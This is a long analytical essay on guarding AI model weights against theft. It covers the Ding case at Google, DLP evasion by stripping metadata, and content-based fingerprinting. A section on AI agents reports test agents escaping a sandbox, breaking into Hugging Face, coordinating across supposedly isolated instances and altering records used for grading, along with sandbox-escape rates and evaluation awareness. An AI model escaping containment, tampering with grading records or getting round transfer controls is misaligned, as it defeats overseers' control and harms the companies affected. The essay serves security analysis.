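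If nobody reads the log until after the transfer, it can help identify who was responsible and support a prosecution. That may deter an employee with a career to lose. It will have less effect on an intruder using the employee's account, because the entries point to the employee. The log also cannot recover weights that have already been sent. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the second Kimi K3 file would take a little over two minutes to send and the whole model about three and a half hours. A security team that reviews relabelling every morning could easily be too late to stop either transfer.

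So the traces that relabelling leaves help investigators and provide some deterrence, but they can prevent a transfer only if a person or other software acts on them within those few minutes or hours.

### Labels against accidents

Defenders of labels can reasonably say that most leaks are careless. For example, an employee shares a folder with an entire partner company when only one person needed it. The five-premise argument does not apply here, because the employee is not trying to get past the rule. A label rule can easily stop the transfer, and the employee will probably be grateful.

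Labels also make deliberate theft slightly harder to excuse. An employee who sends out a file labelled Confidential can claim not to have noticed the label, but that claim is less believable if they first lowered the label and typed in a false reason.

The number of leaks is a poor measure of the danger from stolen weights. A rule that stops 99 accidents and misses one deliberate theft has a 99 per cent success rate, but the company has still lost its model permanently. *Multilevel Security* describes a more cautious assumption behind military systems, that most staff are careless and some are dishonest. A company that makes the same assumption can keep its labels for the careless majority, as long as it does not count them as a defence against dishonest staff.

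### Default deny and its cost

Default deny is useful because administrators of any large system will overlook something. It keeps a file type that nobody thought about inside the network, whereas rules that allow anything not explicitly blocked would let it leave. A researcher who needs to send such a file complains to the administrator, who then learns about the gap.

Whether this fixes a metadata-based control depends on what counts as approval. If the control permits only files labelled Public, it will stop a copy that has lost its label, so removing the metadata no longer gets the file through. But the holder may still be able to label the file "Public", which would put it in the permitted set P even though that set is now smaller.

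The requester must not be able to produce the approval. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access a particular object. A company could approve transfers in a similar way by having a second person examine the file and then recording its hash and permitted destination on a server that the requester cannot write to. Ordinary hashes work well here because an altered file no longer matches the approved hash and stays blocked.

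This version of default deny defeats the argument if the approver has independent evidence. Nobody can read 17 gigabytes of numbers, so the approver needs a tool that tests the contents or a reliable record of where the file came from. An approver who goes by the file's name and the researcher's explanation is relying on evidence the holder wrote, so the scheme adds a delay but little security.

Review can cause substantial delays. If 50 researchers each send four large files a day across the boundary, reviewing the 200 requests at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours, or about a full working day for two people. Researchers would wait longer than five minutes, particularly in the evening. Approvals by hash also expire quickly, because a training run that saves a new version of a model every hour produces a file with a new hash each time. The natural response is to grant standing exemptions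 for a folder, a project or a file type. These exemptions save a great deal of work, but they bring back decisions based on metadata.

How much default deny disrupts work depends largely on where the company applies it. Most large transfers in AI research probably run between a developer's own storage and its own computing clusters, and default deny at the outer edge of the network would not affect them. Files for partners and openly published models would still need approval, but there should be far fewer of these. Applying the same rule to every internal transfer would interrupt researchers all day.

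A company can also reduce the number of people who need to move weights. Anderson thought that even the computers of 1972 could support a secure query system if its builders were trustworthy and its users could not write their own programs. A researcher who needs only test scores could use a similar interface without ever having a weight file to send.

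## How insiders have got past data loss prevention

Between May 2022 and May 2023, a Google software engineer named Linwei Ding uploaded 1,255 internal documents from his work laptop to a personal cloud account. Google had data loss prevention (DLP) software and logged the uploads, but did not discover them until the end of December 2023. A member of its security team later told a jury that the way Ding copied the documents had removed the author and folder information that the software relied on. The documents were about AI chips and data centres and did not include model weights, but the case is useful because the trial revealed an unusual amount of detail about a large company's controls.

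### What Google recorded

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had legitimate access to confidential material about them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google's DLP system monitored and logged certain transfers into and out of the network, and the company also logged employees' activity more generally, including file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox.

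A separate database combined door badge records with the internet addresses from which employees logged in. If someone's badge and account appeared in different places, the system was supposed to send the security team an "Impossible Location Signal". Google also automatically limited network access for employees travelling to certain countries, including China.

The indictment describes the DLP system as monitoring and logging, and does not mention blocking. So even if the software had recognised Ding's files, it would probably only have generated an alert for somebody to review.

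### How the copies lost their context

Ding had kept notes in Apple's Notes application since his first day at Google. According to The Wire China's detailed account of the trial, one note summarised a self-help book and another was about soft skills. He also pasted in text and screenshots from Google's confidential intranet. On 21 May 2022, he converted 129 files from the application into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. Further uploads in June and July brought the total to nearly 600 documents. Prosecutors alleged that 55 of them were trade secrets.

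Matt Linton, a member of the Google team that investigated Ding, testified that Ding's copying and pasting was "stripping away contextual information" used by WebProtect, the software that should have flagged the uploads. This information included identifiers of a document's authors and the internal folder it came from. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) similarly reports that a Google security manager testified that the copies had lost the information identifying Google's authorship. The pasted text was still as useful to an engineer as the original, even without the metadata that the control relied on.

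Ding may not have chosen this method to defeat WebProtect. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the jury he had bypassed Google's monitoring. The indictment states only that the method "helped" him evade immediate detection. His lawyers said he took the notes to help him remember his work. An employee who just wanted to keep notes in one place would have removed the same attributes without knowing that WebProtect existed.

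The case is therefore fairly weak evidence about skilled thieves. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling. But that makes the control look worse, because ordinary copying and pasting got past it.

Some useful metadata did survive in the laptop's logs, where investigators later found that many of the uploaded files had names matching Google's internal codenames for its most advanced AI chips. A rule that looked for those codenames might have caught them. Either Google had no such rule, or it did not lead anyone to Ding. He could have got around one by renaming the files, but he apparently left many of the names unchanged.

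### The alert in December 2023

Google did notice a much smaller upload that Ding made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. The Wire China reports that it contained 66 files. Some had information about Google employees, so the security team worried that he might be planning to leave and recruit his colleagues.

Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, called Ding by video on 8 December. Fuller noticed that the room was very dark and thought Ding was not in the office. Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning. Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one, and that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work at Google. He then signed a "self-deletion affidavit" stating that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public information from his job. Fuller closed the case.

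By then, Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages to his first account and founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. The affidavit, like the stated purpose in a transfer request, relied on the word of the person under investigation. Searching Ding's past uploads would have been a much better check. Google did this three weeks later and found records going back to May 2022, so the same evidence was presumably available on 8 December.

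An earlier search might have limited what Ding did after the uploads, though it could not have undone them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He emailed his resignation on 26 December, so the download came after the interview.

Google's logs contained other clues. In August 2023, Ding uploaded a video from his work computer to his personal account and made it viewable by anyone with the link. Prosecutors said it showed him explaining technology Google had built. According to The Wire China, the logs showed that an executive at MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup incubator, opened the video three days later.

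Ding falsified his badge records by having his intern scan his badge at the entrance to his office building on 4, 6 and 8 December, while he was in China. She testified that employees often swiped badges for one another after Google brought in a return-to-office policy. With Ding's badge in California and his laptop in China, the Impossible Location Signal should have alerted the security team. According to The Wire China, Google failed to flag the discrepancy, so either the signal did not work or nobody acted on it. Surveillance footage later showed that the intern had used the badge.

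### The outside tip

Google discovered the larger theft through Ding's own publicity. On 24 November, he had presented Zhisuan to investors at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing. MiraclePlus published an account of the event the next day, with a biography describing his work on Google's computing platform.

In late December, someone outside Google told the company about the presentation. About an hour later, security staff suspended Ding's intranet access, then searched his past activity and found the uploads. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload and almost eight since the last one to that account.

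Ding could still use his laptop the morning after his suspension. He entered the campus with a guest badge and repeatedly failed to log in to the network. The laptop's activity logs then recorded him deleting thousands of the PDFs he had made. Google locked the laptop remotely about an hour after he arrived. Deleting the PDFs did not erase the record of the uploads, and the FBI later found more than 1,000 of the files in his personal account.

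Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific" in an interview with The Wire China. That seems a fair judgement of the detection, which missed a year of uploads. The logging was much better. Once investigators had a name to search for, Google used the logs to reconstruct those uploads within days.

### Six million events a day

Google's witnesses also described how much the company has to monitor. One system logs about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and the software that tracks uploads and downloads from company devices records 6 million events a day.

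If detection software wrongly flagged one harmless event in every thousand, it would produce about 6,000 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 500 hours, or a full working day for more than 60 people.

The proportion of alerts that point to a real theft depends on how rare theft is. Let *p* be the share of events that are thefts, *d* the chance that the software flags a theft, and *f* the chance that it flags a harmless event. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged event is a theft is

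*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

On 21 May 2022, Ding uploaded 129 files. If each counted as one event out of 6 million, *p* was about 0.00002. Even if the software had flagged all of them (*d* = 1), only about 2 per cent of that day's alerts would have concerned Ding. From May 2022 to May 2023, his 1,255 documents would have made up about one event in 1.7 million.

Cutting the false alerts to 60 a day would require a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per cent. A stricter rule could achieve that rate but would usually miss more thefts.

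Grouping events by person helps more. Ding's lawyers said that over 160,000 people could open many of the documents he took, which is a rough guide to how many people might generate the 6 million daily events. If the software assessed each person's whole day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would raise 160 false alerts a day instead of 6,000. Ten analysts could review them all at half an hour each. They would also be much more likely to notice 129 uploads to a personal account if these appeared as one case.

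This calculation assumes that the software can detect a suspicious upload. If it checks for author and folder metadata that the copied file no longer has, *d* is close to zero, and hiring more analysts will not help.

### The defence's case on access and labels

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not qualify as trade secrets, partly because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. In their closing argument, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), they cited the number of people with access, the lack of confidentiality notices on some documents, and the fact that some of the information was already public in patents. Grant Fondo, one of the lawyers, said, "They weren't labeling things correctly." In the opening statements, his colleague Lora Krsulich had complained that Google marked a picture of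 a cartoon "Confidential".

The jury convicted Ding anyway. But if the lawyers were right about the labels, a DLP rule that looked for the word "Confidential" would have missed the unmarked documents and wrongly flagged the cartoon, even if nobody had tampered with a file.

The claim about access is harder to reconcile with the indictment, which says that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. The defence said that the wider group could open "many" of the documents, so the rest may have been more restricted. If 160,000 people could open a document, a log entry showing that an engineer had read it would hardly have been suspicious.

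### How many documents and secrets

Published counts of what Ding took range from 105 to 14,000, mainly because they measure different things. The U.S. Department of Justice's first *Indictment* (2024) gave a lower minimum than the one that replaced it a year later. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives the government's total.

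| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Unique files with confidential information, as of March 2024 | U.S. Department of Justice |
| More than 1,000 files | The same, as of February 2025 | U.S. Department of Justice |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything Ding transferred between spring 2022 and spring 2023 | Courthouse News |
| 105 documents | Those that prosecutors said contained trade secrets | Courthouse News |
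| 2,425 pages | Pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets | The Wire China |
| 66 files | The separate upload that Google noticed in December 2023 | The Wire China |

The two indictments gave minimums, so neither contradicts the total of 1,255. About one document in twelve contained alleged secrets. Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories and brought two charges for each category, making 14 counts. Bloomberg Government reported from the opening statements that Ding transferred over 14,000 files, which does not fit the other figures. "Files" is almost certainly a mistake for "pages".

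### The verdict and the sentence

On 29 January 2026, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Department of Justice called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

Judge Vince Chhabria refused on 29 June to overturn the trade-secret convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports. But on 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant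 to give it any secrets. The evidence suggested only that, by late 2023, Ding hoped to make money from them.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a fine of $25,000. The US State Department sanctioned Ding's business network in October, while he was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

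The maximum for each theft count was ten years, so the sentence may disappoint companies that rely on prosecution to deter their staff. Other insiders have received much longer terms. The U.S. Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, a former engineer at a Southern California company who pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets. Gong transferred more than 3,600 files, and the stolen technologies included systems that the U.S. government uses to detect nuclear missile launches.

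### Photographs of screens

Another Google case shows what may happen after a company detects an insider. In February 2026, a federal grand jury indicted three engineers: Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* lists charges including conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent unless proven guilty.

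Prosecutors allege that Samaneh Ghandali transferred hundreds of Google files, including trade secrets, to a third-party communications platform. The technology allegedly stolen in the case related partly to processor security and cryptography. Google's internal security systems detected her activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. She then allegedly signed an affidavit saying she had not shared confidential information with anyone outside Google. Ding signed his own statement about four months later.

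Prosecutors say she and Khosravi then spent months photographing hundreds of computer screens showing confidential information from Google and from Khosravi's employer. They could still see the Google material because they had copies on personal devices. Prosecutors also say she took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen the night before the couple travelled to Iran in December 2023.

If this is true, revoking her access stopped further copying from Google's network but did not affect the copies she already had. DLP software would also have missed the photographs, because no file left the computer. A photograph has none of the original document's properties, and it shows a label only if the label is visible on the screen.

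### Documents, weights and thieves who were caught

Photography works for documents because a few dozen pages can contain a valuable secret. It is useless for a file as large as the 17-gigabyte piece of Kimi K3, and copying and pasting the file into a notes application would be far too slow. Someone stealing weights would need a program to move them, and the transfer would be far larger than anything Ding sent. Even at a generous one megabyte per page, his 14,000 pages would total only 14 gigabytes, spread over almost a year. A limit on outbound data might stop a theft of weights but miss a theft like his.

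Stolen weights would also be easier to use than the documents Ding took, because nobody would have to rebuild anything from them. At Ding's trial, the two sides disagreed about whether the documents would have let anyone rebuild Google's system. Prosecutors said that he could have used them to skip large parts of the design work. Miller (2026) reports in *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears* that Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, thought it very implausible that someone could replicate the system from the documents, but accepted that some of the information would be valuable to competitors. Ding's lawyers said he never used the documents.

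Court cases are also a biased sample of the people who get past DLP, because they include only those who were noticed. Ding was unusually easy to notice because he advertised his experience with Google's technology to a room of investors. Eftimiades said other cases have similar features, but "not quite as blatantly". An engineer who took the same documents and kept quiet might never have appeared in court.

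These cases can also leave out DLP's successes. When the software blocks an upload or an analyst catches one early, the matter may end with a warning from a manager and never reach a prosecutor. The cases therefore don't establish that DLP usually fails, or how often it does. A company could better measure its own failure rate by asking trusted staff to send harmless test documents out of the network, some with their metadata intact and some without, and counting how many alerts reach an analyst.

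## What changes when the holder is an AI agent

Ding took almost a year to upload his documents, and he risked his job and his freedom. An AI agent can have much the same access as an engineer, because developers now use agents to write code, run experiments and test new models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that agents had become so common inside the company that older methods of controlling access and monitoring activity no longer suited them.

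| | Human insider | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Works at the pace of a person, for part of the day | Works at the pace of software, day and night |
| Number of copies | One person, perhaps with a few accomplices | Hundreds or thousands can run at once |
| Knowledge of file formats | Varies widely | Can usually write a conversion program on request |
| Persistence | Gets tired, bored or nervous | Continues until it finishes, runs out of budget or somebody stops it |
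| Deterrence | Risks dismissal and prison | Has neither to fear, but responds to training and instructions |
| Access | Follows from a job that changes slowly | Follows from each task, and is often broad so that the agent can work alone |

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts Kimi K3's files. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym test to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which was responsible for most of the activity. According to OpenAI, the agents worked in isolated sandboxes without direct internet access. The company had turned off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full abilities.

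The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared service that supplied it. From 8 July, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in this service to reach the internet. There they found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to enter part of its production infrastructure. They obtained more credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories.

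The best account of the scale is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). The three, who work for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also altered small parts of some records they expected to be judged by, although OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors saw.

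The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents' activity on the internal network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and made some fixes. It resumed testing on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly announced the break-in, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to it. Like Google, OpenAI had useful records but was slow to understand them.

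### Controls that fail together

OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several independent, overlapping controls, because "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". In July, its outbound network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got out through the software service, so the network controls depended on the security of that service.

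Controls that read metadata often fail together. Suppose a company checks outgoing files on the laptop, at the network gateway and in cloud storage, and each check misses one theft in ten. If the checks are independent, a theft gets past all three only once in a thousand attempts. But if all three read the same sensitivity label, they miss the same thefts, so one attempt in ten still succeeds, and adding a fourth check of that label would not help.

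OpenAI has since put two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one at the wider computing cluster. It is also adding controls to stop agents from changing their own network boundaries, which resembles Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

### Fast, numerous and persistent agents

The July incident averaged roughly nine messages and files a minute for five days. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 195 hours to read them all. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

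A control's rules are also harder to keep secret when there are many agents, because agents can share what they learn. In July, some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments so that the others could learn from the result. If hundreds of agents can learn from one agent's blocked transfer, the company may need to pause all of them while somebody investigates. OpenAI is building tools that can halt tests by type of agent or task.

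Grouping events by person would have made Ding's uploads much easier to notice, but it works less well when agents share accounts. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for the software service. Giving each agent a separate identity would help, though the monitoring software would also have to look for patterns across agents, since any one of them may do little that looks suspicious.

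Persistence helps an agent until its task turns out to be impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed with one another. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the discussions.

A transfer control can accidentally make a legitimate task impossible. If DLP software wrongly blocks a file that an employee needs to send, the employee will probably complain to an administrator, but an agent might look for another way to send it. False alarms therefore do extra harm when the holder is an agent, because they may encourage it to get around the control.

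### File formats and access to weights

In April 2026, Anthropic described its model Claude Mythos Preview as very capable at software engineering and cybersecurity, and therefore better at working around restrictions. Converting a weight file from one format to another is a much more ordinary task that an AI developer might legitimately give an agent. An agent can therefore defeat a label rule without trying to, much as Ding may have got past Google's software by accident.

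It is less clear how much access agents need. An agent that writes code or compares test scores can usually query a model through a restricted interface, but one that converts or debugs the model may need to read the weights themselves. If the 50 people allowed direct access under RAND's benchmark each ran 20 agents with the same permissions, the number of holders would rise by 1,000 while the number of people stayed at 50.

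Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It has also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Neither measure depends on an agent leaving a file's label unchanged.

Companies have some advantages over agents that they don't have over staff. They can give an agent a new sandbox for every task, record every command and read much of its written reasoning. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring this reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In principle, a company can also stop an agent everywhere at once. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later it found and stopped another version.

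### Instructions in place of deterrence

Training may be a poor substitute for the threat of punishment, even though a developer can reward the behaviour it wants. OpenAI found that the research model sometimes earned rewards by cheating during training, and that it probed its surroundings more often over part of that period.

Plain instructions seem to work better than one might expect. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gives its models routine tasks inside deliberately weakened sandboxes. Something outside the sandbox, such as a file or login credential, would make the task easier. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test included more than 1,700 scenarios and that Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards in its released products.

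Models were 68 to 96 per cent less likely to reach outside their sandbox when they were told what kind of sandbox it was and given six explicit rules. Giving them a tool for reporting problems, as an alternative to exploiting a weakness or abandoning the task, cut the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. With both measures and an automatic check on their actions, the models reached outside in at most 3.7 per cent of scenarios.

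These measures take little effort and are worth taking. But they work only when the agent is inclined to follow them, just as a labeling rule works only when staff are honest.

### Ability and inclination

An agent's ability to get past a control can diverge widely from its inclination to try, as Anthropic's recent models show. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes improvements in coding and reasoning, so Mythos 5.2 is probably at least as able to escape a sandbox as its predecessors. Yet in a separate test of more than 1,800 scenarios, it used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox 3.1 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Faisal.

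Siren gave a similar result with a narrower measure, which counted only uses that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The rate was 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5 and between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for the newest models, figures that Loupia (2026) also reports in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. The newest models still reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, but they rarely misused what they found there.

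A model's inclination to compromise infrastructure can also change without any change to the model. OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary use, and found that this inclination could fall more than a hundredfold.

For a transfer control, the two combine simply. If agents carry out *N* tasks, try to take weights in a fraction *a* of them, and get past the control in a fraction *m* of those attempts, the expected number of thefts is

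*N* × *a* × *m*.

Better training and instructions lower *a*, while better controls lower *m*. If the control only reads attributes the agent can change, *m* may be close to 1, and the company then relies almost entirely on the agent's good behaviour. *N* can also be very large. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards or launching other agents without permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored during internal use, which could still mean up to 100 cases in every million. In these cases, the model was trying to finish users' tasks, not to steal anything.

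The low rates may also be too optimistic, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit transcripts, and argues that Anthropic has offered little or no estimate of how such awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audits were separate from the sandbox tests, so the 43 per cent figure cannot be used to correct the 3.1 per cent rate.

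Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sensibly treats ability and inclination as separate claims, since the company could be wrong about only one of them. The report says that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely.

### An outsider directing the agent

An agent that doesn't intend to steal model weights may still help someone else steal them. An intruder using an employee's account could ask the agent to send a file to a supposed testing partner, or an attacker could plant misleading instructions in material the agent reads. The agent might then give a false explanation of the transfer's purpose while believing it to be true.

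Tests like Siren provide little evidence about this risk because they measure what a model does when nobody asks it to break the rules. Controls that limit what the agent can reach are more useful here. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that credentials kept out of a sandbox cannot leak from it "regardless of whether the cause is a user", the model or an attacker. Likewise, if the agent never has a readable copy of the weights, the company does not need to work out who is directing it.

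Outsiders can also use their own agents. OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately use groups of agents, and considers such attacks on companies a credible near-term threat.

### The case for scepticism

There appears to be no public case of an AI agent stealing a frontier model's weights. The agents in the July incident did not take any from Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's list.

The serious incidents of 2026 also came from unusual tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

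In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and that the safeguards were again off. In all these tests, the developers or evaluators had asked the models to attack computer systems, which is a very different task from converting files for a research team.

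The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how often an ordinary agent would try to take weights. They are also weak evidence about whether one could move 1.56 terabytes unnoticed, since four code repositories are probably tiny by comparison.

The tests are much better evidence of what agents can do than of what they usually do. An attacker running their own agents has no reason to keep the safeguards on, so the test settings may resemble a real attack more closely than everyday use. The barrier that failed at OpenAI was a network boundary the agents had no permission to change, which is stronger than a label in a file they are allowed to edit. Agents that can cross such a boundary should have little trouble with the label.

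## Detection that reads the content of a file

A control that reads the numbers in a weight file can still recognise the file after relabelling, so the first premise of the argument against metadata-based controls does not apply to it. Its value to the company depends on how much the holder can change the contents and still have a working model. The simplest checks recognise only an exact copy, while the best can recognise a model after a great deal of further training. None of them can recognise weights that the holder has encrypted.

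### Exact hashes

A company can store the hashes of its weight files and block any outgoing file whose hash matches one of them. False matches are so unlikely that the company can ignore them.

But any change to a file's contents breaks an exact hash match. *Using Approximate Matching to Reduce the Volume of Digital Data*, by Breitinger, Winter and colleagues, describes the same limit in digital forensics, where investigators search huge collections for known files. Exact hashes therefore work much better for approving files than for blocking them.

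### Similarity hashes

Similarity hashes give similar values for similar files. ssdeep, a common program, cuts a file into chunks at points that depend on the content, hashes each chunk and joins the results. To compare two files, it counts the edits needed to turn one joined hash into the other and converts the count to a score from 0 (nothing in common) to 100 (effectively identical). *SIREN* (2025), a paper on identifying software on supercomputers (unrelated to Anthropic's test of the same name), explains this comparison. sdhash picks out sequences of bytes that would rarely occur by chance, and TLSH summarises how often short patterns occur across the whole file. *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026) calls these three the most common options for recognising malware and notes that their accuracy depends on the score chosen as the threshold for a match.

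In *Evaluation of Network Traffic Analysis Using Approximate Matching Algorithms* (2021), Göbel, Uhlig and Baier tested whether such programs could work inside DLP software at a network gateway. They sent files chosen at random from a collection of 4,457 documents, web pages and images over a network connection, and measured how well each program recognised them from individual packets. The best, mrsh-cf, recognised 97 per cent of the files at four gigabits per second. At that speed, the 17-gigabyte Kimi K3 file would take 34 seconds to pass through.

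False matches were a serious problem. In one run at a lower speed, mrsh-cf correctly recognised 2,000 files but also reported 1,904 that nobody had sent. The false matches covered only 2.4 per cent of a file on average, compared with 83 per cent for the true ones, so requiring a minimum share of the file to match removed about nine in ten false matches. *File Detection on Network Traffic Using Approximate Matching* (Breitinger and Baggili, 2014) had earlier reported false-positive rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 on simulated traffic. If the higher rate applied to each packet, 17 gigabytes of harmless video would produce over 1,000 false matches, so a control would have to wait for many matches before blocking anything.

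These programs tolerate small edits and can often recognise part of a file. Weights are harder to recognise than documents, because further training slightly changes numbers throughout the file and may leave few long runs of bytes intact. The test collection contained no weights. According to Göbel and colleagues, ssdeep also cannot hash files larger than two gigabytes.

### File structure

The header of a safetensors file reveals its format and the model's architecture, but many models share both. Cisco points out that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks, so a description of the architecture cannot show whether someone copied the weights.

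The control also has to be able to read the file's format. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) describe a tool they built that reads two common weight formats directly. They had to leave out four of the 41 models they first chose as references because the developers had published those four only in a third format.

When a control has only a fragment of a file, without the header, it can try to infer the format from how often each byte value occurs. In *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to do this for images, audio, video, documents, archives and encrypted data. It classified 83 per cent of 2,048-byte fragments correctly. Again, the formats did not include model weights, so the figure is only a rough guide to how well a weight detector would do.

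### Fingerprints computed from the weights

Two files can differ in almost every byte and still hold nearly the same model, for example when one stores the weights less precisely. Weight fingerprints handle this by comparing the numbers instead of the bytes. A common measure is cosine similarity. If *x* and *y* are lists of weights from the same positions in two models, it is

*x* · *y* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖),

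which is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The method works because models trained from different random starting weights end up with unrelated weights, even if they have the same architecture. Further training of an existing model usually changes its weights only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a Mistral model with a copy stored at about four bits per weight and got a similarity of 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Their tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes.

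Other fingerprints summarise each layer of a model. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, take the weight matrices in each layer and compute

*t* = √(Σ σᵢ²),

where the σᵢ are the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. The sequence of *t* values from the first layer to the last forms a curve, and related models have similar curves even when they differ in size. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit combines five signals, including a curve of this type and a direct comparison of weights.

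Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) give the comparison a formal error rate in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Their test generates *T* variants of one model that its training process could equally well have produced, then counts how many resemble the second model as closely as the real one does. If the two models were trained independently, the chance that none do is 1 in *T* + 1. This error rate depends on assumptions about how the first model was trained, which usually hold. The test can miss a related model whose owner has deliberately disguised it, so Zhu and colleagues built another test for that case, which does not have an exact error rate.

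| Study | What it compared | Result | Tried against a deliberate adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact test | 210 pairs among 21 models | Found all 69 related pairs | No |
| Zhu and colleagues, test for disguised models | 141 independent pairs and a range of related ones | Clearly separated the related pairs | Yes, a simulated one |
| Cisco, Model Provenance Kit | 111 pairs | 96.4 per cent correct | No |
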